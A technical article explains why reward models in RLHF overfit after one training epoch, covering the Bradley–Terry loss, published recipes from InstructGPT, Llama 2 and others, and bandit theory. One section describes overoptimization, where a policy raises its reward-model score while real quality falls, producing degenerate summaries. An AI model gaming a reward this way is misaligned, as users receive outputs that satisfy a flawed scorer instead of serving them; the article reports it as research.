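# Overfitting in language-model reward models and the practice of training for one epoch

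## What a reward model is and what overfitting means for it

A reward model is a language model that takes in a prompt and a response and outputs a number scoring how good the response is. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. They then use the scores to train a chatbot or to choose among its answers. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since 2022, developers have reported that a reward model often gets worse at judging new comparisons when training continues past a single pass over the data. Stopping after one pass is now the most common practice, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). Whether one pass is right for a particular model depends on the data, the training settings and which measure the developer watches.

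### From language model to scores

An ordinary language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, and a final output layer turns that list into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Those scores give the probabilities for the next token. To build a reward model, developers take this output layer off and put on a much smaller one with a single output. In the usual construction, which Lambert sets out with code, the new layer reads the hidden state $h$ at the last token of the response and computes

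$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h + b$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $w$ a list of weights as long as $h$, and $b$ a constant. The new layer knows nothing at the start. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, filled theirs with random values before training it to judge summaries of Reddit posts. Everything underneath comes from a model that has already been through a great deal of text, and training can change that part too: Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, updated every weight of reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion of them.

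A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt and a label for which one the judge preferred. The preferred response is called "chosen" and the other "rejected". For example, if the prompt asks how to get red wine out of a carpet, the judge might prefer a response that starts with blotting over one that starts with scrubbing. The label doesn't record how much better the chosen response was, or whether both were poor.

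A trained reward model's scores have two main uses. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot being trained (the "policy") writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses to the same prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's weights. Aouad and colleagues used values of n up to 8,192.

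### The Bradley–Terry loss

The labels are verdicts on pairs, but the model has to output a number for one response at a time. A statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects the two. It gives each item $i$ a positive strength $p_i$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$, so that the score $r_i$ can be any number, and dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_i}$ gives

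$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a preference pair, the quantity inside the sigmoid is the margin $m$: the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. A positive margin means that the reward model ranks the pair as the labeler did.

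Training makes the observed labels as probable as possible. That comes to the same thing as minimizing the negative logarithm of their probability, and this is the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) = \log\left(1+e^{-m}\right)$$

The last column of the table gives the size of the loss's slope at each margin, $1-\sigma(m)$, which determines how strongly the pair affects the weights.

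| Margin | Probability given to the label | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 | 0.269 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 | 0.731 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| −5 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 0.993 |

A reward model that gives every response the same score has a loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) on any data set, so this is the loss for pure guessing. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons improved very little over near-chance loss, whatever their size.

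The table also shows that a pair the model ranks correctly by a wide margin adds almost nothing to the loss, while a pair it ranks wrongly by a wide margin adds roughly the size of that margin. The loss never reaches zero, and increasing a positive margin still lowers it a little, however large the margin already is.

Only differences between scores enter the formula. Scores of 3 and 2 give a margin of 1 and a loss of 0.313, and so do scores of 103 and 102. Because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, adding a constant to their scores doesn't change the loss, even if the constant varies from prompt to prompt. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data set averaged 0. Doubling every score, however, doubles every margin,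 which changes the loss but not the rankings.

The formula above assumes that the label is certain. A more general version, which *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) takes as its starting point, has a label $y$ for each pair of responses $a$ and $a'$:

$$-\,y\log\sigma\big(r(a)-r(a')\big) - (1-y)\log\sigma\big(r(a')-r(a)\big)$$

When $y=1$, the judge preferred $a$, so the second term is zero and the ordinary loss remains. A label of 0 or 1 is called a hard label, while a value in between, such as 0.8, is a soft label that gives the probability that $a$ is the better response. Human preference data nearly always uses hard labels, even when the labeler was unsure.

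### Epochs, steps and learning rates

Developers train a reward model in batches. A batch is the set of examples the model processes for one update to its weights, and each update is one training step, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* calls an "iteration". An epoch is one full pass over the training set. Aouad and colleagues had 300,000 comparisons in their largest training set and used 600 for each update, so one epoch took 500 steps. A second epoch would have meant another 500 steps on the same comparisons. Papers measure batch size in different units. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the report on OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used a batch size of 64 prompts, each with several ranked responses, so one batch could hold as many as 2,304 comparisons.

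At each step the training program works out the gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and rate at which the loss changes. It then moves the weights a short way downhill:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient on the current batch (which optimizers such as Adam rescale first) and $\eta$ for the learning rate. The learning rate is small when training starts from a model that already works. Lambert gives the example of OLMo 2, an open language model whose developers used a peak rate of 0.0003 for the original training on large amounts of text and 0.00001 for the later tuning on instructions. Aouad and colleagues also used 0.00001 for their reward models.

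They kept the learning rate constant. Many developers vary it during the run on a learning-rate schedule, often raising it from near zero in a short warm-up and then lowering it. Ouyang and colleagues lowered theirs along a cosine curve to 10% of its initial value. Such a schedule depends on the total number of steps, so developers have to choose the number of epochs before training begins. That choice also affects the first epoch, because halfway through a two-epoch run the learning rate is still well above its final value. A checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from that point therefore differs from the model a one-epoch run would have produced.

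### Pairs kept out of training

Developers cannot use the loss on the training pairs to decide how long to train, because it usually keeps falling. They therefore split their preference pairs into a training set, the only part used to update the model's weights, and a validation set, which they use to compare settings or choose among checkpoints. Some also keep a test set, which they use for neither purpose. If developers pick the best of twenty checkpoints by validation score, that score partly reflects luck. A test set gives an estimate free of that luck, provided they don't then go back and choose again. Developers don't always use these names strictly. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and reserved 10% of them as what they called a test set, which they used to compute what they called the validation loss.

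How the data is split matters as much as the size of the split. If two pairs share a prompt, or even a response, and one lands in the training set and the other in the validation set, the validation pair is hardly new to the model. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by user, so no customer with prompts in the training set also had prompts in the validation or test set.

Held-out accuracy is the share of validation pairs, which are kept out of training, that have a positive margin. Validation loss is the average Bradley–Terry loss on the same pairs. For example, suppose four validation pairs have margins of 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.3. Three are positive, so accuracy is 75%, and the losses of 0.127, 0.313, 0.474 and 0.854 average 0.442. If the last margin were −3, accuracy would still be 75%, but the average loss would rise to 0.991, which is worse than the 0.693 from giving each response a 50%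 chance of being preferred.

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, but 100% is not a realistic ceiling because people disagree about which response is better. The researchers in the Reddit project agreed with each other on 73% of comparisons, give or take 4 points. A reward model that matches people's choices on 70% of unseen pairs may therefore have already learned most of what it can from the labels. If a model matches 95% of its training labels, it has very probably learned many that another labeler would have reversed.

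### Overfitting and overoptimization

Overfitting means that a model keeps improving on its training pairs while its performance on unseen pairs from the same source gets worse. In an invented example, a reward model correctly ranks 74% of its training pairs and 71% of its validation pairs after one epoch, and 93% and 67% after three. During the extra passes, it learned things about the training pairs that do not hold for others. Ouyang and colleagues saw validation loss get worse in this way when they trained the InstructGPT reward model for more than one epoch.

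The words "from the same source" exclude drops in accuracy caused by a change of labelers. Ouyang and colleagues also trained reward models on the judgments of four groups of labelers and tested them on a fifth. Accuracy was 69.6% for the new group, against 72.4% for the labelers who had supplied the training data. A model could show that gap without having overfitted.

Overoptimization is a failure of the policy in which the reward it earns from the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its responses falls. Stiennon and colleagues optimized policies to different degrees against an early version of their reward model and asked labelers to compare the resulting summaries with ones people had written. Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labelers liked them less, and eventually the reward model's predictions became negatively correlated with human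 preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, an overoptimized policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby". It summarized quite different posts in the same style.

Gao and colleagues measured the same curve without human judges. A 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labeled the comparisons instead, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. When the researchers optimized a policy against one of the smaller models, the policy's gold score rose at first and later declined.

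Overfitting shows up on a validation set before any policy exists, and the remedy is to change how the reward model trains. Overoptimization appears only when someone uses the scores as a target, because the search for high scores leads to responses unlike any in the preference data, and the scores for those responses can be badly wrong. A validation set drawn from the preference data contains no such responses. In *Over Optimization*, a chapter from the web edition of his book, Lambert writes that an overfitted model fails to generalize to new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimized policy does get better, but at a task that was never quite the right one. Researchers don't always keep the two terms separate. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, wrote "overfits" in the caption to their graph of overoptimization.

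Overfitting in a reward model and a policy's exploitation of its errors are still related. Lambert lists overfitting among the possible sources of the errors that a policy exploits. Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size or amount of training data, but described their evidence for this as weak. A good validation loss therefore gives some reassurance, but no guarantee, that a reward model will hold up when a policy trains against its scores.

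An overfitted reward model makes more frequent or larger errors in scoring new responses than an earlier checkpoint from the same run would have. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling both rely on these scores, so the errors can lead to worse answers. The training loss does not reveal the problem because it keeps improving while the model overfits.

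## What developers reported about training for one epoch

Most published statements about training length are a sentence or two in a methods section or an appendix. Three teams wrote that they had tried longer runs and got worse reward models. Others chose a single epoch as a precaution, or because earlier papers advised it. None of them included a graph of validation loss or held-out accuracy against the number of epochs with the claim, so readers have no measurements to check it against.

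### The InstructGPT recipe

OpenAI's report on InstructGPT gives the fullest early account. Ouyang and colleagues trained a single reward model with 6 billion weights and used it for policies of every size. They had also tried reward models with 175 billion weights, which could reach a lower validation loss but trained less stably and made reinforcement learning require much more compute. The smaller model started from a version of GPT-3 already tuned on public question-answering and reasoning data sets. They said they chose this starting point mostly for historical reasons, since others gave similar results.

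The training set held labelers' rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. With 64 prompts in a batch, one epoch took roughly 516 updates. The learning rate started at 9 × 10⁻⁶.

Raising or lowering the learning rate by up to 50% (between 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 13.5 × 10⁻⁶) gave similar performance. But training for several epochs quickly caused the model to overfit, with "obvious deterioration in the validation loss".

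The team used strong language and was watching the right quantity, but they gave no figures for how many epochs they tried or how far the loss rose. They also didn't say whether held-out accuracy fell, which matters because validation loss can rise while accuracy stays the same. Readers therefore can't tell from the report how much a second epoch would have reduced this model's accuracy or the quality of the final chatbot. The team didn't object to repeating data in general, since they trained their supervised models, which learn from example answers instead of comparisons, for 16 epochs.

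### Overfitting within a single pass

Ouyang and colleagues also saw a reward model overfit during its first epoch. They traced this to the way they had arranged their comparisons.

To collect comparisons faster, they showed each labeler between four and nine responses to a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of $K$ responses implies a verdict on every pair of them, and the number of pairs is

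$$\binom{K}{2} = \frac{K(K-1)}{2}$$

Nine responses therefore give 36 pairs, and each response appears in eight of them. The last two columns of the table show how many times the model must score a response to cover all the pairs, first when each pair is a separate example and then when the pairs from one prompt stay together.

| Responses ranked | Pairs | Pairs containing a given response | Scorings, separate pairs | Scorings, grouped pairs |
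|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 12 | 4 |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| 9 | 36 | 8 | 72 | 9 |

When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one data set as separate examples, pairs from the same ranking landed in different batches. The model could then receive up to eight updates from one response within a single epoch (fewer if two of its pairs shared a batch). For example, if the labeler ranked the blotting answer first of nine for the earlier question about red wine on a carpet, that answer would appear eight times, always as the chosen response. By the later appearances, the model could lower its loss by recognizing the text, even if it had learned nothing about good cleaning advice. The researchers themselves said only that the model tends to overfit after one epoch, so repeating data within an epoch also makes it overfit.

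The pairs also contain less information than their number suggests. If the labeler ranked A above B and B above C, then A must rank above C, so the third pair adds nothing new about the labeler's opinion. A good sorting procedure can order nine responses with 19 comparisons, a little over half of the 36 pairs. If the labeler badly misjudges one response, up to eight labels can be wrong, because each response appears in eight pairs.

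### How grouping by prompt works

The remedy was to keep all the pairs from a prompt together. The training program scores each of the nine responses once and computes the 36 margins from those nine scores. It then averages the 36 losses and counts the average as one item in the batch. If the responses are numbered from best to worst, the loss for one prompt is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}}\sum_{i<j}\log\sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

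A batch can still hold up to 64 × 36 comparisons (the researchers dropped ties), but each response is now used in only one update per epoch.

Averaging also lets opposing pulls on a response cancel before the weights change. Suppose that the model starts out giving all nine responses the same score. Every margin is 0, so every pair has a slope of 0.5. The response ranked $k$-th lost to $k-1$ others and beat $9-k$, which makes the derivative of the loss with respect to its score

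$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{prompt}}}{\partial r_k} = \frac{0.5}{36}\big[(k-1)-(9-k)\big] = \frac{k-5}{36}$$

Training pushes each score in the direction opposite to its derivative. The top response gets an upward push of 4/36, the bottom response gets an equal downward push, and the fifth, with four wins and four losses, gets none. If the pairs are scattered across the epoch, the fifth response instead gets four upward and four downward pushes at different times, each computed after the earlier ones have changed the model.

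Ouyang and colleagues reported that grouping stopped the overfitting and gave much better validation accuracy and loss, though they again gave no figures for the improvement. Grouping also saved a lot of computation, as the table's last two columns suggest.

Their explanation is plausible, but grouping the pairs did more than stop the repetition, and some of the gain could have come from the other changes. When pairs are separate, a prompt with nine ranked responses counts six times as much as a prompt with four, because it supplies 36 pairs instead of 6. The averaged loss gives both prompts equal weight. The number of updates may also have changed. A run with 64 separate pairs per batch would make up to 36 times as many updates per epoch as a run with 64 prompts per batch, but the researchers didn't report the batch size for the shuffled version.

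Training for one epoch can still repeat the same response several times. If a developer splits rankings into separate pairs, the model may process each response three to eight times in a single epoch. If the pairs from each ranking are grouped, it processes each response only once per epoch. Data sets that started as pairs can have the same problem if a response appears in several pairs. Counting how often each response occurs in the training file takes little effort and measures repetition better than the number of epochs does.

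### Llama 2

Meta had a similar experience with far more data. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the reward models were trained for one epoch because earlier experiments had shown that training longer "can lead to over-fitting". This is weaker than the InstructGPT statement because it doesn't specify how often longer training did harm, or how much.

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, both starting from checkpoints of its chat model. It used 1,418,091 comparisons of its own and about 1.5 million more from public data sets. It trained the helpfulness model on all of its own helpfulness comparisons plus samples of the safety and public data. It trained the safety model mainly on safety comparisons, with about a tenth of the data on helpfulness. Each update used 512 pairs, so one pass over Meta's own comparisons alone would take about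 2,770 updates. The peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the model with 70 billion weights and 1 × 10⁻⁵ for the smaller ones. After a short warm-up, the rate fell along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, as it did for InstructGPT.

They also changed the loss. Meta's annotators recorded how strongly they preferred the chosen response, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The researchers subtracted an offset from the margin before applying the sigmoid, and made the offset larger for strong preferences:

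$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m - \text{offset})$$

With an offset of 1, for example, a pair with a margin of 1 has a loss of 0.693 instead of 0.313, so training keeps widening the gap between the two scores for longer. The developers who reported overfitting therefore didn't use the plain Bradley–Terry loss for their final models, though they didn't specify which loss they had used in the earlier experiments.

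Meta's annotators compared only two responses at a time, a format the team chose mainly to get more varied prompts. The overfitting on this data therefore could not have come from splitting longer rankings into many pairs. The usual cause, training on the same pairs a second or third time, is more likely.

The researchers set aside 1,000 comparisons from each batch of new annotations as a test set, so they could have measured the effect of a second pass. Instead, they plotted accuracy against the amount of data and the size of the model. Accuracy improved with both and had not levelled off at the largest amount of data. New comparisons were evidently still helping at a scale where, by the team's account, repeating old ones could hurt. The annotations arrived weekly, so the "earlier experiments" probably used smaller training sets than the final models did. The report doesn't show whether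 a second pass would have done less harm with more than a million comparisons.

### A precaution from 2019

The practice is older than these reports of harm. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained reward models from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million weights, for policies that would continue stories in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style and summarize news articles and Reddit posts. They trained the reward models for a single epoch "to avoid overfitting to the small amount of human data", but reported no two-epoch run for comparison.

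The datasets were small. The style tasks worked well with 5,000 human judgments, and the largest summarization runs used 60,000. One epoch took about 625 updates for the style tasks, at a batch size of 8, and about 1,875 for those summarization runs, at a batch size of 32. The labels were also noisy. Each labeler picked the best of four responses, and two labelers made the same pick on only 46% of Reddit summaries and 38% of the cheerful continuations, where random picks would agree 25% of the time.

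Their loss for a choice of response $b$ among four was

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\frac{e^{r_b}}{e^{r_0}+e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}+e^{r_3}}$$

With two responses, this loss becomes the Bradley–Terry loss. With four, the reward model scores all of them together and uses them in the same update. This setup therefore didn't repeat responses across updates, as happened later when Ouyang and colleagues split rankings into pairs.

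In some runs, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels while the policy was training, and retrained the reward model 19 times as the labels came in. Each time, they started again from the original language model with a new random output layer and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. An early label could be used in 20 separate trainings, but only once in each. Updating one model on the growing data set instead would train it on the earliest labels up to 20 times, even though each round lasted one epoch.

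Ziegler and colleagues also mentioned overfitting in a different experiment, in which they tried to use one network as both reward model and policy. They hoped that sharing would strengthen the reward model and save computation. But they had at most 60,000 labeled samples for the reward model and 2 million episodes for the policy, where an episode is one prompt and the policy's response. Training on one labeled sample per episode would mean going through the labels about 33 times. Because of this imbalance, they found that they could not maintain performance on both tasks without training the reward model for many epochs, which led to overfitting. They gave up after several attempts. This is some evidence against dozens of passes, although reinforcement learning was changing the same weights. It is weak evidence about a second pass in a reward model trained by itself.

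### Recipes from 2025

The most direct recent statement is in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes how NVIDIA trained a family of reasoning models. The developers started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open language model with 72 billion weights, and trained it as a reward model on human preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. They used a batch size of 256, a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶ and one epoch. They also tried longer schedules and reported that one epoch gave the best results.

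At least one team checked again three years after InstructGPT, with a model twelve times as large and a learning rate less than a quarter as high. But the evidence is no more detailed than before. The developers didn't say in their recipe what they meant by "best". It could mean validation loss, accuracy on a public benchmark or the quality of the policy they trained afterwards, and a reward model can improve on one of these while getting worse on another.

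Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), another group at NVIDIA, trained a Bradley–Terry reward model for one epoch in *RLBFF* because, they said, such models overfit beyond it. They cited two 2024 papers for this, *Iterative Data Smoothing* and a paper on NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data set, and reported no comparison with longer training themselves. They were mainly interested in a different kind of reward model, which takes a principle such as "clarity of expression" as input along with the response. Its score is the log-probability of answering "Yes, the response satisfies this principle" minus the log-probability of answering "No". They also trained these models for one epoch, but only to make the comparison with the Bradley–Terry model fair.

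The developers saved checkpoints during training and listed the best step for each model, which gives a rough idea of how much of the epoch each one used. The Bradley–Terry model processed 128 responses, or 64 pairs, at each step. Its training data had the same prompts and responses as a feedback data set with 40,821 samples, so an epoch would take about 640 steps. Its best step was 350, a little over halfway. One of the models that judge principles trained on 33,000 single responses at 128 per step, so an epoch would take about 258 steps. Its best step was 256, almost at the end of the epoch.

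The researchers didn't say how they picked these steps, and luck may have played a part. Still, the first figure suggests that a full epoch can be more training than a reward model needs. A developer who saves only the final weights of a one-epoch run can't check whether an earlier checkpoint from that run was better.

Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers Yes or No. They set the run to three epochs. The model wrote eight new attempts for each prompt in a batch, so returning to a prompt did not mean repeating the same training text. Even so, the version they judged best came from the first epoch, at step 170. With 128 prompts per batch and the same 33,000 samples, that is about two-thirds of the way through the epoch.

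### The recipes side by side

The table gives the settings the developers chose and their grounds for the number of epochs.

| Reward model | Preference data | Epochs | Peak learning rate | Grounds given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 774 million weights | Up to 60,000 choices among four responses | 1 | 1.77 × 10⁻⁵ | Precaution; no comparison or curve |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 6 billion | Rankings for 33,000 prompts | 1 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | Own longer runs had clearly worse validation loss; no curve |
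| Touvron and colleagues, up to 70 billion | Mixtures from a pool of 2.9 million pairs | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ (largest) or 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Own longer runs could overfit; no curve |
| *Nemotron-Cascade*, 72 billion | Human preference pairs | 1 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | Own longer runs gave worse results; no curve |
| Wang and colleagues, Bradley–Terry, 70 billion | About 40,000 pairs | 1 (best step near the middle) | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Earlier papers; no curve |
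| Wang and colleagues, generative, 32 billion | 33,000 judgments of single responses | 3 (best step in the first) | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | None; no curve |

Only the InstructGPT, Llama 2 and Nemotron-Cascade papers report that training a separate reward model for longer gave worse results. Their agreement is some evidence that longer training does harm, because the work was done at different companies with different labelers and base models. The evidence would be stronger if the developers had published the runs. Developers who try a second epoch and see no difference have little reason to mention it, so the published remarks probably overstate how often a second epoch does harm. Papers that adopt one epoch because an earlier paper recommended it make the practice more common without testing it again.

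The table also shows how widely the one-epoch recipes vary. The largest learning rate is nearly 18 times the smallest, and the data ranges from thousands of judgments to millions. Ziegler and colleagues worried about overfitting because they had so few labels, a reason that would hardly apply to Meta's collection. One epoch may be a sensible default across this range, but nothing in the recipes suggests that the best stopping point is exactly at the end of the first pass.

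Like Lambert, *RewardBench 2* (2025), which introduced a set of tests for reward models, called one epoch common practice. It cited six works in support, including the InstructGPT and Llama 2 reports and Anthropic's 2022 paper by Bai and colleagues on training a helpful and harmless assistant. It also cited four works that got strong results with two or more epochs, including the paper on Skywork, a curated collection of 80,000 preference pairs. One paper from 2024 appears in both lists, perhaps because it describes more than one reward model. A strong result after one or two epochs doesn't show how well the same model would have done with more or fewer, so the RewardBench 2 team trained its own reward models for one, two and three epochs.

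## Why a second pass over preference data does harm

During the first epoch, every preference pair is new to the reward model. An update on one pair helps with later pairs only if it captures something they have in common, such as a preference for answers that address the question. By the second epoch, the model has already trained on every pair, so it can also lower its loss by reproducing the labels from the first epoch. This explains how a second pass can do harm, but not why the harm should appear so soon in reward models. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's supervised models for 16 epochs but its reward model for only one. The possible reasons lie in the labels, the loss and how thinly the comparisons cover the range of responses.

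### Labels that go against the majority

InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, give or take 1.5 points. That figure gives a rough idea of how many labels a reward model would do better not to fit. Suppose that most people would prefer one particular response in each pair, and that each labeler picks it with probability $q$, independently of the other labelers and equally often on every pair. Two labelers agree when both pick it or both miss it, so

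$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.726 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2(0.726)-1}}{2}\approx 0.84$$

About 16% of the labels then go against the majority. A second group of labelers, who supplied no training data, agreed with each other on 77.3% of comparisons, which implies a share of 13%.

Some pairs are harder to judge than others, and allowing for this raises the estimate. At the opposite extreme from the assumption above, people would be unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Agreement of 72.6% would then require even splits on 55% of pairs, and half the labels on those pairs, or 27% of all labels, would go against whichever answer was called right. Any mixture of easy and hard pairs gives a figure between 16% and 27%, so one in six is the low end. The independence assumption could also be wrong. If labelers share a bias, for instance towards longer answers, they agree more often,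 and their shared mistakes don't show up as disagreement.

A minority label may reflect the labeler's unusual tastes rather than an error, but a model that learns it will usually predict the next person's choice less well. Under the equal-difficulty assumption, a model that always picked the majority's response would match 84% of the labels in both the training and validation sets. A model could exceed 84% training accuracy only by reproducing minority labels. Accidental labels pull the weights in unrelated directions during the first pass and their effects tend to cancel out, but the model can fit them individually in later passes.

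When preference data contains wrong labels, a reward model can learn them through repeated training on that data. The form of the loss helps explain why training would concentrate on those labels.

### A loss with no finite minimum

In each update, a pair with margin $m$ gets a weight of $\sigma(-m)$, the magnitude of the Bradley–Terry loss's slope at that margin. This weight never reaches zero, however wide the margin. If the model already ranks every training pair correctly, doubling the weights of its final layer would double every margin and lower the loss, and doubling them again would lower it further. No finite set of weights minimizes the loss, so training can keep raising the margins for as long as it continues.

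Growing margins eventually raise validation loss when some labels go against the majority. If a model picks the majority's response on every validation pair, always with the same margin, and 16% of the labels disagree, its average loss is lowest, at 0.45, when the margin is about 1.6. At a margin of 3 the loss is 0.54, and at 5 it is 0.83, which is worse than the 0.693 from guessing. Accuracy stays at 84% throughout, so overconfidence alone can make validation loss much worse.

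The weights also give more influence to the pairs that the model ranks wrongly. The weight is 0.05 at a margin of 3 and 0.95 at a margin of −3, so one pair at −3 counts as much as 20 pairs at 3. If 84 of 100 training pairs have a margin of 3 and the other 16 have a margin of −3, those 16 supply 79% of the total weight, compared with 16% at the start of training, when all the margins were 0.

Late in training, the pairs that the reward model still ranks incorrectly tend to be those whose labels conflict with what it has learned from the rest of the data. Some are useful exceptions, such as a short answer that was better than a long one. Others have labels that most annotators would disagree with. The loss weights each pair only by its margin, so it does not distinguish between the two kinds.

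This argument has two limits. A pair's weight sets only the size of its push on the model's billions of parameters, not the direction, and the pushes from different wrong pairs may partly cancel. The argument also applies to any classifier trained on yes-or-no labels, because the usual loss for those has the same form, but developers train many such classifiers for dozens of epochs, so something else must explain why reward models overfit so fast.

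### Options with a single comparison

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao trace overfitting to options that the data hardly cover. They replace the language model with a multi-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which a learner chooses among several options ("arms"), each of which gives a reward. In their version, the learner observes only which arm won each comparison and keeps a table with a separate score for each arm.

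Their example has three arms with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, arm 1 beats either of the others with probability $\sigma(1)=0.73$. The data contain 1,000 comparisons of arms 1 and 2 but only one of arms 1 and 3.

Arm 1 wins about 731 of the 1,000 comparisons with arm 2 and loses about 269. A wider margin lowers the loss on the wins and raises it on the losses, so the fit settles at $\log(731/269)=1.0$, the true difference. Arm 3 appears in only one comparison, against arm 1, so there is no opposite outcome to limit the margin. If arm 3 wins, as it does 27% of the time, the loss $\log(1+e^{r_1-r_3})$ keeps falling as $r_3$ rises, and the fitted $r_3$ goes to infinity. A policy that follows these scores picks arm 3 and earns 0 instead of 1. If arm 1 wins, the fitted $r_3$ goes to minus infinity, which puts the arms in the right order but with unjustified certainty.

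Theorem 2.2 in the paper makes this general. It concerns the population loss, which is the average over all comparisons that could arise and is the quantity that validation loss estimates. For any number of comparisons $n$ above 500, there is a three-armed problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the fully fitted scores have a population loss that exceeds the loss of the true rewards by any amount one cares to name. The proof draws arms 1 and 3 with probability $1/n$ and arms 1 and 2 otherwise. The chance of exactly one comparison between arms 1 and 3 is

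$$n\cdot\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}=\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-1}>0.36$$

Arm 3 wins that comparison with probability above 0.26. Multiplying this by 0.36 gives 0.09, a lower bound on the chance that the population loss is unbounded and a policy also chooses a worthless arm. The loss is also unbounded when arm 1 wins, because arm 3 would win some future comparisons, so the bound for the loss alone could be 0.36.

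The researchers add that with more arms the probability can come close to 1. But they also state that if the mix of comparisons stays fixed while their number grows, the fitted scores converge to the true rewards. The problem in the bandit comes from arms with too few comparisons, however large the whole data set is.

### What one step of training does

Theorem 3.1 offers a reason why stopping early works. Start all the arms at the same score and take one gradient step on the whole data set. Every margin is 0, so every comparison has a weight of 0.5. Because the loss averages over $n$ comparisons, each win for arm $a$ contributes $-1/(2n)$ to the derivative with respect to its score, and each defeat contributes $+1/(2n)$. With a learning rate of $\alpha$ and a starting score of 0, the new score is

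$$r(a)=\frac{\alpha}{2n}\big(\text{wins}(a)-\text{losses}(a)\big)$$

The paper states the result with $\alpha$ in place of $\alpha/(2n)$, which changes the scale of the scores but not their order. The next table applies the formula with $\alpha=1$ to the three-armed example when arm 3 has won its only comparison. The last column sets arm 2's score to 0.

| Arm | True reward | Wins | Losses | Score after one step | Score at convergence |
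|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 731 | 270 | 0.230 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0 | 269 | 731 | −0.231 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.0005 | +∞ |

After one step, arm 1 correctly ranks first. Arm 3's lucky win barely moves its score, because a rarely compared arm can't build up a large surplus of wins over losses. But the rule is crude. It puts arm 2 far below arm 3 although they are equally worthless, and it would rank an arm that won 600 of 1,000 comparisons above one that won 90 of 100.

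One gradient step is also much less than one epoch, which took about 516 updates for InstructGPT, but a separate calculation suggests that the conclusion still holds. Suppose that each comparison in the example triggers its own update at a learning rate of 0.01, the rate in the paper's bandit simulations. One pass brings the margin between arms 1 and 2 close to its correct value of 1, because a thousand comparisons each move it slightly. Arm 3's score rises by only about 0.006, so the rare comparison has done little damage by the end of the epoch.

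### From separate arms to a network

The same calculation shows that harm appears far more slowly in the bandit than in a reward model. Theorem 2.2 is correct, but it describes a limit that no training run approaches. Arm 3 gains between 0.005 and 0.006 per pass at first and would need about 60 passes to overtake arm 1. Harm to the population loss takes far longer, because comparisons with arm 3 make up only about a thousandth of the total. To raise the loss by 0.1, arm 3 would need a lead of about 137 over arm 1. Each pass adds exponentially less to the lead as it grows, so this would take more than $10^{50}$ passes.

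The paper's own bandit simulations, with 60 comparisons and 10 or 20 arms, are less extreme, but the standard method's loss still rose with repeated passes. The average loss apparently weighted every pair of arms equally, so rare comparisons counted for more than they would in a validation set from the same source. When the researchers used the standard loss to train language models of 125 million to 3 billion weights as reward models, the models began to overfit after one to two epochs, a very different timescale from the bandit's.

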